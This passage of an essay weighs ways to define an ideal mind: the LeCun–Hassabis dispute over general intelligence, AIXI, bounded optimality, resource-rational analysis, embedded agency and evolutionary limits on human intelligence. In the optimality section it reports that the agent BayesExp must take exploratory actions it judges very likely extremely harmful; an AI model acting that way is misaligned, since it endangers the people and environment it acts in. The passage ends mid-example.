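Weighting problems equally therefore means assuming that the past is no guide to the future, which is far from neutral. After a thousand sunrises, the possibilities in which the sun rises again would weigh as much as those in which it doesn't. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so good learners have no advantage there.

### The dispute over "general" intelligence

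In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The technology news site The Decoder reported both sides in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

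LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people could invent chess, science and jumbo jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both are good points, but about different things, since a species can be poor at a game and still have an extraordinary range of abilities. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun also said that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they can't. On this view, the invention of chess is no evidence of how people would do on problems they can't imagine.

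The two sides disagree less about theory than their tone suggests. According to The Decoder, Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and the large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which are general-purpose computers in the mathematical sense, and that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

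LeCun and three co-authors answered this in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argue that it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

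They are right that Hassabis's kind of generality is too easy to achieve. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory and a suitable learning program would have it, so it can't show that one mind is better than another. But no finite mind could meet their own standard, and their argument about fractions depends on how problems are weighted. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and there are 2^1024 (a number with more than 300 digits) possible rules for sorting those combinations into two classes. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. But almost all of them are irregular tables that have no description much shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers, and hardly anyone would ever need one. Saying that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems means giving each of these tables the same weight as the rule for telling ripe fruit from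 unripe fruit. If regular rules count for more, human intelligence may look quite general.

Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar argument to reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that an agent with finite energy can't prepare for infinitely many tasks, because the share for each task would shrink to zero. This follows if the agent divides its energy equally. But if it uses half on the most heavily weighted task, a quarter on the next and so on, every task gets some energy and the total stays finite. The no-free-lunch theorem requires equal weights, which Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't have. The measure also doesn't require strong performance in every environment, since it only adds up an agent's successes.

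Goldfeder and colleagues make a more convincing practical case for specialisation. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which made dramatic progress because its designers concentrated on one scientific task. They also note that general planning problems can require impossible amounts of computation in the worst case, whereas an agent built for a narrower set of problems can exploit the structure of those problems. They doubt that one system could predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialists could, though they add that it might if it developed specialised parts inside itself. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because a generalist that beat the specialists would count as a collection of specialists.

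### What "important" means in the definition

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal for AI research than general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. In their abstract, the first requirement covers only *important* things that humans can do. A system that could never learn to tell jokes as well as a good comedian would fail the formal definition, but it would fail the abstract's version only if telling jokes is important.

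The words "important" and "utility" exclude countless useless tasks, such as memorising the irregular tables described above. They correspond to the weights in the formula for an overall score. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined utility or explained how to decide which tasks matter. They suggest economic value or agreement in society as possible criteria, and say that their argument is largely independent of the choice.

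This is true of their argument that researchers should reward fast learning rather than imitation of people, but not of the comparison between two systems. Suppose one system needs a day to learn a protein task and 30 days to learn a laundry task, while another needs 10 days for each. If both tasks count equally, the second system is faster, with an average of 10 days against 15.5. If the protein task carries 90 percent of the weight, the first system is faster, with an average of 3.9 days. Weighting tasks by economic value could also give a different answer from weighting them by what a society agrees is important. By economic value, a cure for baldness might matter more than a cure for a disease that mainly kills poor people, but many societies would reject that ranking.

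The definition sets a threshold that many systems could pass, and some of them would learn faster than others, so it doesn't identify a best mind. It does involve a purpose, but that purpose comes from what people find useful, and the definition doesn't require thinking to have a natural purpose.

### Whether the world can supply the weights

The no-free-lunch theorem averages performance over all conceivable problems, but our world isn't a random problem. Physical laws hold from one day to the next, so anyone who learns from experience benefits. Two methods can be equal on the theorem's average while one is far better in every situation anybody will face. Hibbard draws the same conclusion and holds that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

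The regularity of the world is a reason to reject equal weights, but it doesn't answer Leike and Hutter, because it leaves infinitely many unequal ones. Their dogmatic prior is a weighting over the same computable environments, and both machines in the small example give more weight to simple worlds.

Taking the weights from the actual world would settle more, but AIXI might not score highest. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard observes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, which has to learn everything from the beginning. He writes that no one would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although a driving program would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving. The optimum for our world would probably be specialized for it. It would also depend on which part of the world mattered, since a driver and a surgeon face different problems.

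### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that some reference machines are more natural than others, and that only contrived ones cause the trouble. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller (2010) tried to make this idea exact by treating universal machines as states in a random walk. The probability of moving from one machine to another depends on how long a program it takes to make the first imitate the second. The machines visited most often could have counted as the natural ones if the walk had settled into a stable pattern, but Müller proved that no such pattern exists.

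A less ambitious proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter. This would exclude some extreme cases, but Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the machine itself, perhaps by picking the one with the fewest internal states. Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He accepts that this biases the measure towards environments like ours, and thinks any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people form by using their minds in the physical world. This is a sensible basis for a test, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's ambition to keep the human point of view out of the definition.

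One policy could still be ranked above another if it scored higher on every reasonable machine. In the small example, always going left scores higher than always going right on both machines, by 0.5625 to 0.3125 on one and 0.5 to 0.375 on the other. Someone who accepted only those two machines could call always going left the better policy and leave the learner unranked, as in a partial order. This ranking still depends on which machines count as reasonable, because always going right would score higher on a machine that made B the simplest environment.

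### Optimality in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is defined by an agent's eventual performance, without a choice of weights or a reference machine. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the difference between the best achievable value and the agent's own value shrinks to zero over time. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of that difference over time shrink to zero, so the agent may still make occasional mistakes.

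According to Leike and Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring too early. Lattimore's 2013 thesis describes an agent called BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever machine supplies its initial weights, because it explores more than its own expected reward would justify.

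This is an improvement because an agent's long-run success no longer depends on an arbitrary starting point. But the criterion places no limit on how long an agent may do badly. Suppose an agent's value falls short of the best achievable value by the full amount, 1, for a million steps, and it then acts perfectly. Its average shortfall is 0.1 after ten million steps, 0.001 after a billion, and closer to zero the longer it runs. Both this agent and one that learned the same thing in ten steps qualify as weakly asymptotically optimal, although the difference would matter a great deal to a person with eighty years to live.

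Traps are a worse problem, because at each step the criterion compares an agent with the best possible performance from its present position. If an agent locks itself in a room where nothing it does brings any reward, the best achievable value there is zero, and the agent achieves it. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent can become weakly asymptotically optimal by entering such traps. They also point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

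The difficulty disappears in some worlds where an agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and Hutter report that in one class of these worlds, an agent that maximises its expected reward becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if it plans further and further ahead as time passes. Environment C isn't such a world. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion of optimality for a general agent would be.

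## The best mind for limited time, memory and energy

AIXI has unlimited memory and time to think before each move. Real minds don't, and their limits make it easier to define an optimum. A computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so on any given measure at least one of them has the highest score. Unlike AIXI, that program can run on the computer. But it is the best only for that computer, and another computer may have a better one.

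### Bounded optimality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that no real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that calculated every line of play to its end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules. Having the program first decide how long to think about each move doesn't help much, because that decision also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

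Russell and Subramanian's solution is to compare whole programs instead of single actions. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments, each with its own probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M,

where argmax stands for whichever program has the highest value. The formula needs no separate charge for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results at chess against a given group of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

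In this formula, the options are programs, the measure is utility, the weights are the probabilities of the environments, and the limits are the machine's. As with AIXI, the purpose comes from outside the agent, because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the problem the agent's designer wants to solve.

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. Letters arrived at random intervals, and if no network had finished when the next letter came, the machine had to reject the one it was reading. An existing design used a single network, but Russell and Subramanian calculated the best sequence of networks, in which quick ones give a rough answer in case the next letter comes early. At the best rate, about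 six letters a minute, this sequence performed about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more.

The best program depends on the deadline as well as the machine. In a smaller example of theirs, a machine has three procedures, which produce answers worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure is best. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that procedure has only a 30 percent chance of finishing and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure is then better, because it has a 50 percent chance of finishing and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

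A faster machine can make up for not knowing the deadline. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. The first four programs take at most 15 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, they take less than 4 seconds, so for any deadline between 4 and 8 seconds the universal program has an answer at least as good as the original machine's best. The same reasoning works for other deadlines, but not for all goals, because it assumes that the goals rank the possible actions in the same order and differ only in how much delay matters.

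### When to stop thinking

Suppose a machine has to answer a yes-or-no question. Its first guess has an even chance of being right, and after t seconds of thought its accuracy is 1 − 0.5e^(−t). A correct answer is worth 1 and each second costs 0.05, so the net value of stopping at time t is

N(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t) − 0.05t.

After t seconds of thinking, the machine's accuracy is rising by 0.5e^(−t) per second, while the penalty for time grows by 0.05 per second. The machine should stop when these rates are equal, which happens when e^(−t) = 0.1, so t = ln 10, or about 2.30 seconds. Its accuracy is then 0.95, and its net value, which is accuracy minus the time penalty, is about 0.835.

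A processor twice as fast has an accuracy of 1 − 0.5e^(−2t). By the same calculation, it should stop after 1.50 seconds, with an accuracy of 0.975 and a net value of 0.900.

| Stopping time | Accuracy, ordinary processor | Net value, ordinary processor | Accuracy, fast processor | Net value, fast processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.932 | 0.882 |
| 1.50 s | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.975 | 0.900 |
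| 2.30 s | 0.950 | 0.835 | 0.995 | 0.880 |
| 5.00 s | 0.997 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

After 5 seconds the ordinary machine is almost always right, but it has used so much time that it would have done better to stop after 1 second. With a penalty of 0.10 per second, the best stopping time would be 1.61 seconds, when its accuracy is only 0.90. With a penalty of 0.50 per second or more, the machine should guess immediately. A mind that makes more mistakes than another may therefore be using its time better.

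Each processor has a best stopping time, but there is no best processor in the example because it sets no limit on speed, and faster processors can achieve higher net values. One ten times as fast as the original could achieve 0.972, and one a hundred times as fast could achieve 0.996. Physics would eventually limit this increase, because no signal travels faster than light and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. Energy use could also make a slower processor the better choice. If the fast one used extra energy worth 0.10 per answer, its net value would drop from 0.900 to 0.800, below that of the ordinary one.

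### How well people use limited resources

Some psychologists apply the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, look for the heuristic, or simple rule of thought, with the best balance between results and effort. In simplified notation, it is

h* = argmax (expected value of the result − expected cost of computing it),

over all the heuristics h that a given brain can carry out. The cost includes time and mental resources such as attention, valued by what the person could otherwise have done with them. Lieder and Griffiths don't think that people solve this equation in their heads. In their view, evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, and people only have to use them.

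In one application, researchers compared the steps people took when planning with those of the optimal strategy. People achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, but their steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. This is possible because a strategy can differ from the optimum without losing much. In the stopping example, a machine that stopped half a second too early would still get 99 percent of the best net value. People's good overall performance is therefore weak evidence that they think in the optimal way.

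A more demanding test is to predict a heuristic that nobody has described before. Researchers programmed a computer to search for the best way to choose between bets whose payoffs are hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the computer found a new heuristic, which is to check each bet's payoff for only the most likely outcome and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used this heuristic for the kinds of decision where it was optimal.

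The fit isn't always so good. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they tend to gather too much evidence before answering. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022) reports an experiment that recruited 99 people, in which hurried participants repeated earlier choices more often and responded less to uncertainty. The paper interprets this as a sensible way to save effort. That may be right, but people who coped badly with time pressure might behave much the same way.

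When a resource-rational model predicts badly, researchers revise their assumptions about the goal or the mind's limits and derive a new optimum. With enough revisions, almost any habit could be optimal for some set of limits, so independent evidence of those limits is important. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, the psychologist Rahnev (2020) objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from using optimality as a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and in a reply to their critics (2020) they describe the approach as an advance in method.

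### Better programs and better machines

A machine's results can be improved either by giving it a better program or by removing one of its limits. In the stopping example, if the ordinary processor has been stopping after 1 second, a better stopping rule raises its net value from 0.766 to 0.835, the most that processor can achieve. Switching to the fast processor raises the maximum to 0.900.

Most proposals to enhance intelligence are like the new processor. Memory drugs and embryo selection, for example, are meant to give people more mental capacity. Teaching people statistics is more like a new stopping rule, because it helps them use the capacity they have. So is the intervention in *Pause before action* (2025), a short wait before choosing. The boundary between the two kinds depends on what one treats as fixed. Lieder and Griffiths hold the brain's limits constant within an analysis,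 but note that development or exhaustion may change those limits so much that researchers have to repeat the analysis.

Even if people used their brains as well as possible, that would not be an argument against changing their brains. The ordinary processor does best when it stops after 2.30 seconds, but the fast processor can do better still. However, a new processor may help less than expected if the program stays the same. The fast processor gets only 0.880 if it keeps the old stopping time. If it always runs for 5 seconds, it gets 0.750, which is less than the ordinary processor gets by stopping at 2.30 seconds.

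Removing a limit can't lower the best achievable result as long as the machine can still run all its old programs equally well, but it can lower the actual result if the program doesn't adapt. Suppose a person answers questions by checking every fact in memory, at 0.1 seconds per fact. With 20 facts, a search takes 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.10 from the result at the original time penalty of 0.05 per second. With 200 facts, it takes 20 seconds and subtracts 1.00, the full value of a correct answer. A larger memory would help this person only if they also learned to search just part of it.

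### Approaching an ideal step by step

Improving a mind's memory may not improve the mind overall, even though many people would include a perfect memory in their description of an ideal mind. The economists Lipsey and Lancaster gave a general reason for this in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an ideal requires several conditions to hold together and one of them cannot be met, the best remaining option may violate the others too. They were writing about economic policy, but *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) argues that the same mathematics applies to many other kinds of standard.

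The problem typically arises when the best level of one thing depends on the level of another. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust, 2024) gives the example of a car and petrol, which can get someone to work only in combination. Someone who can't get a car gains nothing by buying the ideal amount of petrol. Daoust also describes a curve with two peaks, one higher than the other. A person who is near the lower peak and can't reach the higher one will do worse by moving towards it.

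In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that people should try to get closer to the ideal of Bayesian theory, a perfectly rational thinker whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Such a thinker would be certain of every mathematical theorem, even one that nobody had proved. *Settling the Unsettled* observes that most people would understandably give an unproved theorem a probability of about 0.5. Staffel holds that rationality comes in degrees and that getting closer to the ideal is worthwhile because less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and guide action better.

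She makes "closer" exact by measuring the distance between a person's beliefs and the ideal ones. In Daoust's illustration, Anna and Bob both know that something has a probability of 0.5, but Anna's degree of belief in it is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.1. The squared distances are 0.0001 for Anna and 0.16 for Bob, so although both are wrong, Anna is much closer to the ideal.

Staffel's view is compatible with the theory of the second best, because reducing the total distance from an ideal is different from meeting as many of its conditions as possible. Daoust shows this with an example in which Anna has degrees of belief in A, B and not-B. Her beliefs in B and not-B should add up to 1. She knows that A and B are independent and have a 0.5 probability of both being true, so her beliefs in A and B should multiply to 0.5. Given a limit on the combinations she can hold, the ideal values are about 0.772,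 0.648 and 0.352, which satisfy two equations that describe the optimum. Daoust then adds an obstacle that makes one equation impossible to satisfy. The closest Anna can now get to the ideal is about 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235. These values also violate the other equation, although she could still have satisfied it.

Daoust chose the obstacle to illustrate the theorem, so the example proves that such cases are possible but not that they are common. It is still a good reason to distrust arguments for enhancement that rely only on an ideal. Someone who proposes to improve one faculty needs evidence that people will do better overall if their other faculties stay the same.

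### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI is outside its world, so nothing in that world can change how it thinks. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A real machine is part of the world it tries to understand. It runs on chips that can overheat, and people or other machines can reprogram it. Researchers often call this the problem of embedded agency, as in Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019).

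The proof that AIXI is optimal may not apply to an embedded agent. It covers only environments that programs can compute or at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute to belong to that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the first is in an environment that it never considers. The proof is still valid for the original class but does not cover that world.

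The most direct repair is for the agent to predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each reward repeats the 0 or 1 that the agent chose. For some sequences of choices, it never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in environments without randomness. The failure may also matter less than it seems, because the proof lets an adversary pick the agent's actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well.

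Wyeth and Hutter have more confidence in reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines will do, including machines that consult the oracle. Both the agent and its possible environments can use the oracle, so the worlds the agent considers include ones with other agents of the same kind, and it can learn about these as it would any other world. A program can approximate the agent more closely the longer it runs. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show what the best agent would be for a machine with a fixed speed and memory. They add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

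In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical theory, which in its most extreme version treats the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs its universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be a useful account of intelligence. Someone would have to decide which bits count as the agent and which futures count as success before asking whether another arrangement would have been better.

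## Whether evolution left human intelligence at an optimum

Natural selection has been adjusting the brain for millions of years, under tight limits of energy and space. If it had produced the best brain possible within those limits, most attempts to make people more intelligent would do harm. But selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, so that brain would be the best for reproducing where our ancestors lived, and might not be the best for passing exams, running a hospital or enjoying life.

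The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig raised the question in a 2011 paper. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* explains their paper by comparing intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high, so most people stay under six feet. Hills thinks that intelligence has similar limits. The comparison is a good reason to expect trouble from a single change, such as longer legs with the same heart, but it is no evidence that someone who also had a stronger heart would be worse off for being tall.

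### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, used the same question to check proposed enhancements. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They count any gain in function beyond health as an enhancement, even a useless one such as sweat glands that produced more sweat. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, therefore ask the question only about *beneficial* enhancements.

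They compare evolution to a great engineer and people to a mediocre one. They don't believe the comparison, but they find it useful to look for where it fails, because a mediocre engineer could still do some good there. He could fit an excellent car with winter tyres if its owner moved somewhere icy. He might own a tool the great engineer lacked. Or he might want something else from the car, and turn the latest BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.

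The winter tyres stand for changed trade-offs, where our surroundings differ from those in which the brain evolved. The new tool stands for the limits on what evolution could produce, and the rain collector for the difference between reproductive fitness and what people value. Bostrom and colleagues are suspicious of any proposal that fits none of these descriptions, because they think it probably has a hidden drawback.

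### Changed trade-offs

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. In newborns, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, it accounts for about 60 percent of metabolism, so mother and child compete for food during pregnancy and infancy. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, put the brain's share of children's resting energy use at up to 65 percent, and report that the danger of food shortages during development seems to have held back the evolution of larger brains in mammals. Walking upright was another constraint, because it requires a narrow pelvis, which limited the size of a baby's head at birth. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and matured for longer afterwards, but a long helpless childhood was much riskier during human evolution than it is now.

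Bostrom and colleagues think that a treatment which slightly increased brain growth before birth, or prolonged it in infancy, would pass their challenge. A larger brain needs more food and a larger head makes birth more dangerous, which would explain why we haven't evolved the change. But food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a large-headed baby by caesarean section. The treatment might still not make people much more intelligent. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in ability between people, and a correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain.

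The demands on the mind have changed as well. A hunter-gatherer had to watch for predators and enemies, and had little use for the ability to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. An example with invented numbers shows how this change can move the optimum. Suppose that a brain divides one unit of energy between concentrating on a task and watching its surroundings, and that each ability is the square root of the energy it gets, so that extra energy helps less and less.

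| Energy for concentration | Energy for watching | Concentration | Watching | Total, both count equally | Total, concentration counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 2.121 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 | 2.236 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.316 | 1.265 | 2.214 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1.732 | 2.598 |

If both abilities matter equally, an even split of energy is best. A drug that moved 0.3 units from watching to concentration would add 0.187 to concentration and take 0.260 from watching. Someone who tested only concentration would call the drug a success. In an office, though, concentration might count double, and then the same drug would raise the brain's total from 2.121 to 2.236, the highest it can reach with one unit of energy. The last row shows that if more food raised the supply to 1.5 units, both abilities could improve.

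Drugs such as methylphenidate and amphetamine seem to shift the mind in this direction. Bostrom and colleagues say these drugs help people sustain focused effort at the expense of more relaxed thinking that takes in the surroundings. They also suggest a similar trade-off for mathematics and literacy, which natural selection has had little time to favour. A person might gain from being better with symbols even if that left less of the cortex for smells, landmarks or movement.

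They are more doubtful about stimulants that reduce the need for sleep. If people slept only to save energy, cheap food would have made much of that sleep unnecessary. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so nobody knows what a person loses by sleeping less.

### Fitness and what people value

A pill that improved long-term memory might reduce fitness and still be good for the person who took it. Bostrom and colleagues use this case to show how their challenge works. They first look for a trade-off that has changed or an obstacle that prevented better memory from evolving. If they find neither, they assume that better memory led to fewer descendants and try to work out why. If people would gladly accept the drawback, the pill passes the challenge. If nobody can think of a plausible drawback, there may be one that nobody has noticed, perhaps a slow illness or a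 subtle loss of some other ability.

Researchers found such a drawback in "Doogie" mice, which geneticists had engineered to have better memories. The mice were also more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. Evolutionary theory doesn't settle whether a person would accept greater sensitivity to pain in return for a better memory.

Other cases are easier to explain. People are often very glad that contraceptives let them have fewer children, but natural selection works against traits that reduce the number of descendants, so it's no surprise that humans never evolved a way to turn off their fertility at will. Bostrom and colleagues also mention anxiety, jealousy and quickly getting used to good fortune, which may have helped our ancestors reproduce while making them miserable.

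A population can also get stuck with a trait that benefits none of its members. Peahens prefer peacocks with extravagant tails, because only a healthy male can grow one. Peafowl in general would do better if males had smaller tails, but a male with a small tail would find no mate. If some human abilities evolved similarly, as ways to impress or outwit other people, competition could keep them at a level that isn't best for anyone. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that this explains human intelligence.

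### What evolution couldn't reach

High-performance silicon chips might have been useful additions to the brain, but no organism could have grown them. That doesn't fully explain why we lack the abilities a chip would give us, since neurons might have provided them in another way. Bostrom and colleagues warn that evolution's inability to make a tool explains why we lack an ability only if evolution had no other route to it. Our lack of fast arithmetic is probably better explained by hunter-gatherers having little use for it.

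Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse, even though a larger one would be an improvement. The appendix may be an example. It can become dangerously infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so it couldn't gradually shrink away. An ability that depended on several genes, and was harmful until all of them were in place, would be just as hard to evolve, but an engineer who knew the genes could change them together.

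Even a useful mutation that faces no such obstacle takes a long time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. Selection may therefore never have caught up with changing conditions, and the human brain may have been imperfect even for life on the savannah.

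In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, the science writer Miles argues that evolution can raise intelligence only so far, and that we have reached the limit. Clever primates are good at cheating, which keeps their groups small. Humans escaped this limit on group size when their brains became complex enough for shared ideas to hold large groups together. From then on, he says, culture shaped human behaviour and selection had nothing left to act on, so nobody anywhere in the universe will evolve to be much cleverer than us.

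Miles gives no data for the claim that selection stopped. Bostrom and colleagues cite studies from 2005 that found signs of recent selection on genes involved in brain development, with one new variant appearing within the last 37,000 years and another within the last 5,800. Those changes may have had nothing to do with intelligence. But if Miles is right and selection for intelligence ended when culture took over, intelligence would have stayed at whatever level it had reached, which would be a reason to doubt that the present level is a peak.

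### What the challenge can't show

A proposal that passes the challenge may still fail in the clinic. A trait may have failed to evolve for several reasons, and finding one doesn't rule out the others. A drug or genetic change can also have side effects unrelated to the trait it is supposed to improve. Bostrom and colleagues offer their heuristic as a supplement to clinical trials and detailed knowledge of how the body works, and say it would be unnecessary if that knowledge were complete.

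Failing the challenge isn't proof of harm either. They recommend caution when nobody knows why a trait didn't evolve, but they would let a long record of safe use outweigh that concern. If several explanations are plausible and some count against the treatment, they treat the choice as an ordinary decision under uncertainty.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution makes things optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for the ways in which it doesn't. They add that someone who overrates evolution will reject too many treatments, so a treatment that passes even that person's test deserves more confidence. The reply is fair, but a more serious difficulty is that plausible stories about prehistoric life are easy to invent and hard to check. For example, a researcher promoting a memory drug can always suggest that memory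 was less useful in the past than it is now.

The challenge also can't determine what counts as an improvement. Bostrom and colleagues list traits that may be good for a person, including memory, intelligence and musicality, and say that readers can substitute their own lists without affecting the argument. The argument doesn't require that a trait ought to serve the effect for which selection preserved it.

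### Trade-offs within the mind

Del Giudice and Crespi group the trade-offs in thinking under four properties that any working system needs. Performance is how well the system does its job, and efficiency is how little time, energy and material it uses. Robustness is the ability to keep working despite damage and noise, and flexibility is the ability to handle a wide range of inputs. Improving one of these properties usually makes another worse.

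Energy limits even single connections in the brain. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, transmits information more accurately if it uses a larger current, but the cell then needs more energy to pump the ions back out. According to Del Giudice and Crespi, synapses in visual pathways transmit less information than they could, but come closer to the best ratio of information to energy.

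The conflict between stability and flexibility is harder to avoid by eating more. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military systems for recognising aircraft in photographs. One matches every picture to a fixed list of models. The other can add new models to its list, so it could discover a secret aircraft, but it may also mistake a familiar plane at an odd angle for a new one. People face the same problem when something surprises them and they must decide whether to change their minds. Those who seldom do so will miss real changes, while those who always do so will be misled by chance events. Dopamine seems to help set the balance, with its activity in the brain's striatum favouring flexibility and its activity in the prefrontal cortex favouring persistence.

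London taxi drivers show how expertise can reduce flexibility. They have to learn a detailed map of the city, whereas bus drivers follow fixed routes. In a 2006 study by Eleanor Maguire and colleagues, taxi drivers had more volume than bus drivers in the middle and rear of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, but less at the front. They were also worse at learning new spatial information.

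People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that this can happen even if the mind is full of trade-offs, because people differ in the resources they can divide among abilities. In the energy example, a person with 1.5 units can be better at both concentrating and watching than a person with one unit, although each has to give up some of one ability to get more of the other. Something like this may happen in real brains. People with high IQs often use less glucose on easy tasks, apparently because their nerve fibres are in better condition and carry signals with less noise and waste.

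This weakens a common argument against raising general intelligence. Every brain faces trade-offs, but that doesn't show that a more intelligent brain must be worse at something else, because some people already have brains that are better all round. The trade-offs do suggest improving general ability by relaxing a limit, since pushing harder on one function is more likely to weaken the others.

### Stimulants and the inverted U

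Many drugs that affect attention have what pharmacologists call an inverted-U effect: performance rises with the dose up to a point and then falls. One likely reason is that people often have to decide when to give up on one thing and try another. Suppose that someone is picking berries, that after t minutes she has picked 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush, and that it takes 5 minutes to walk to the next. Her average rate is

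R(t) = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

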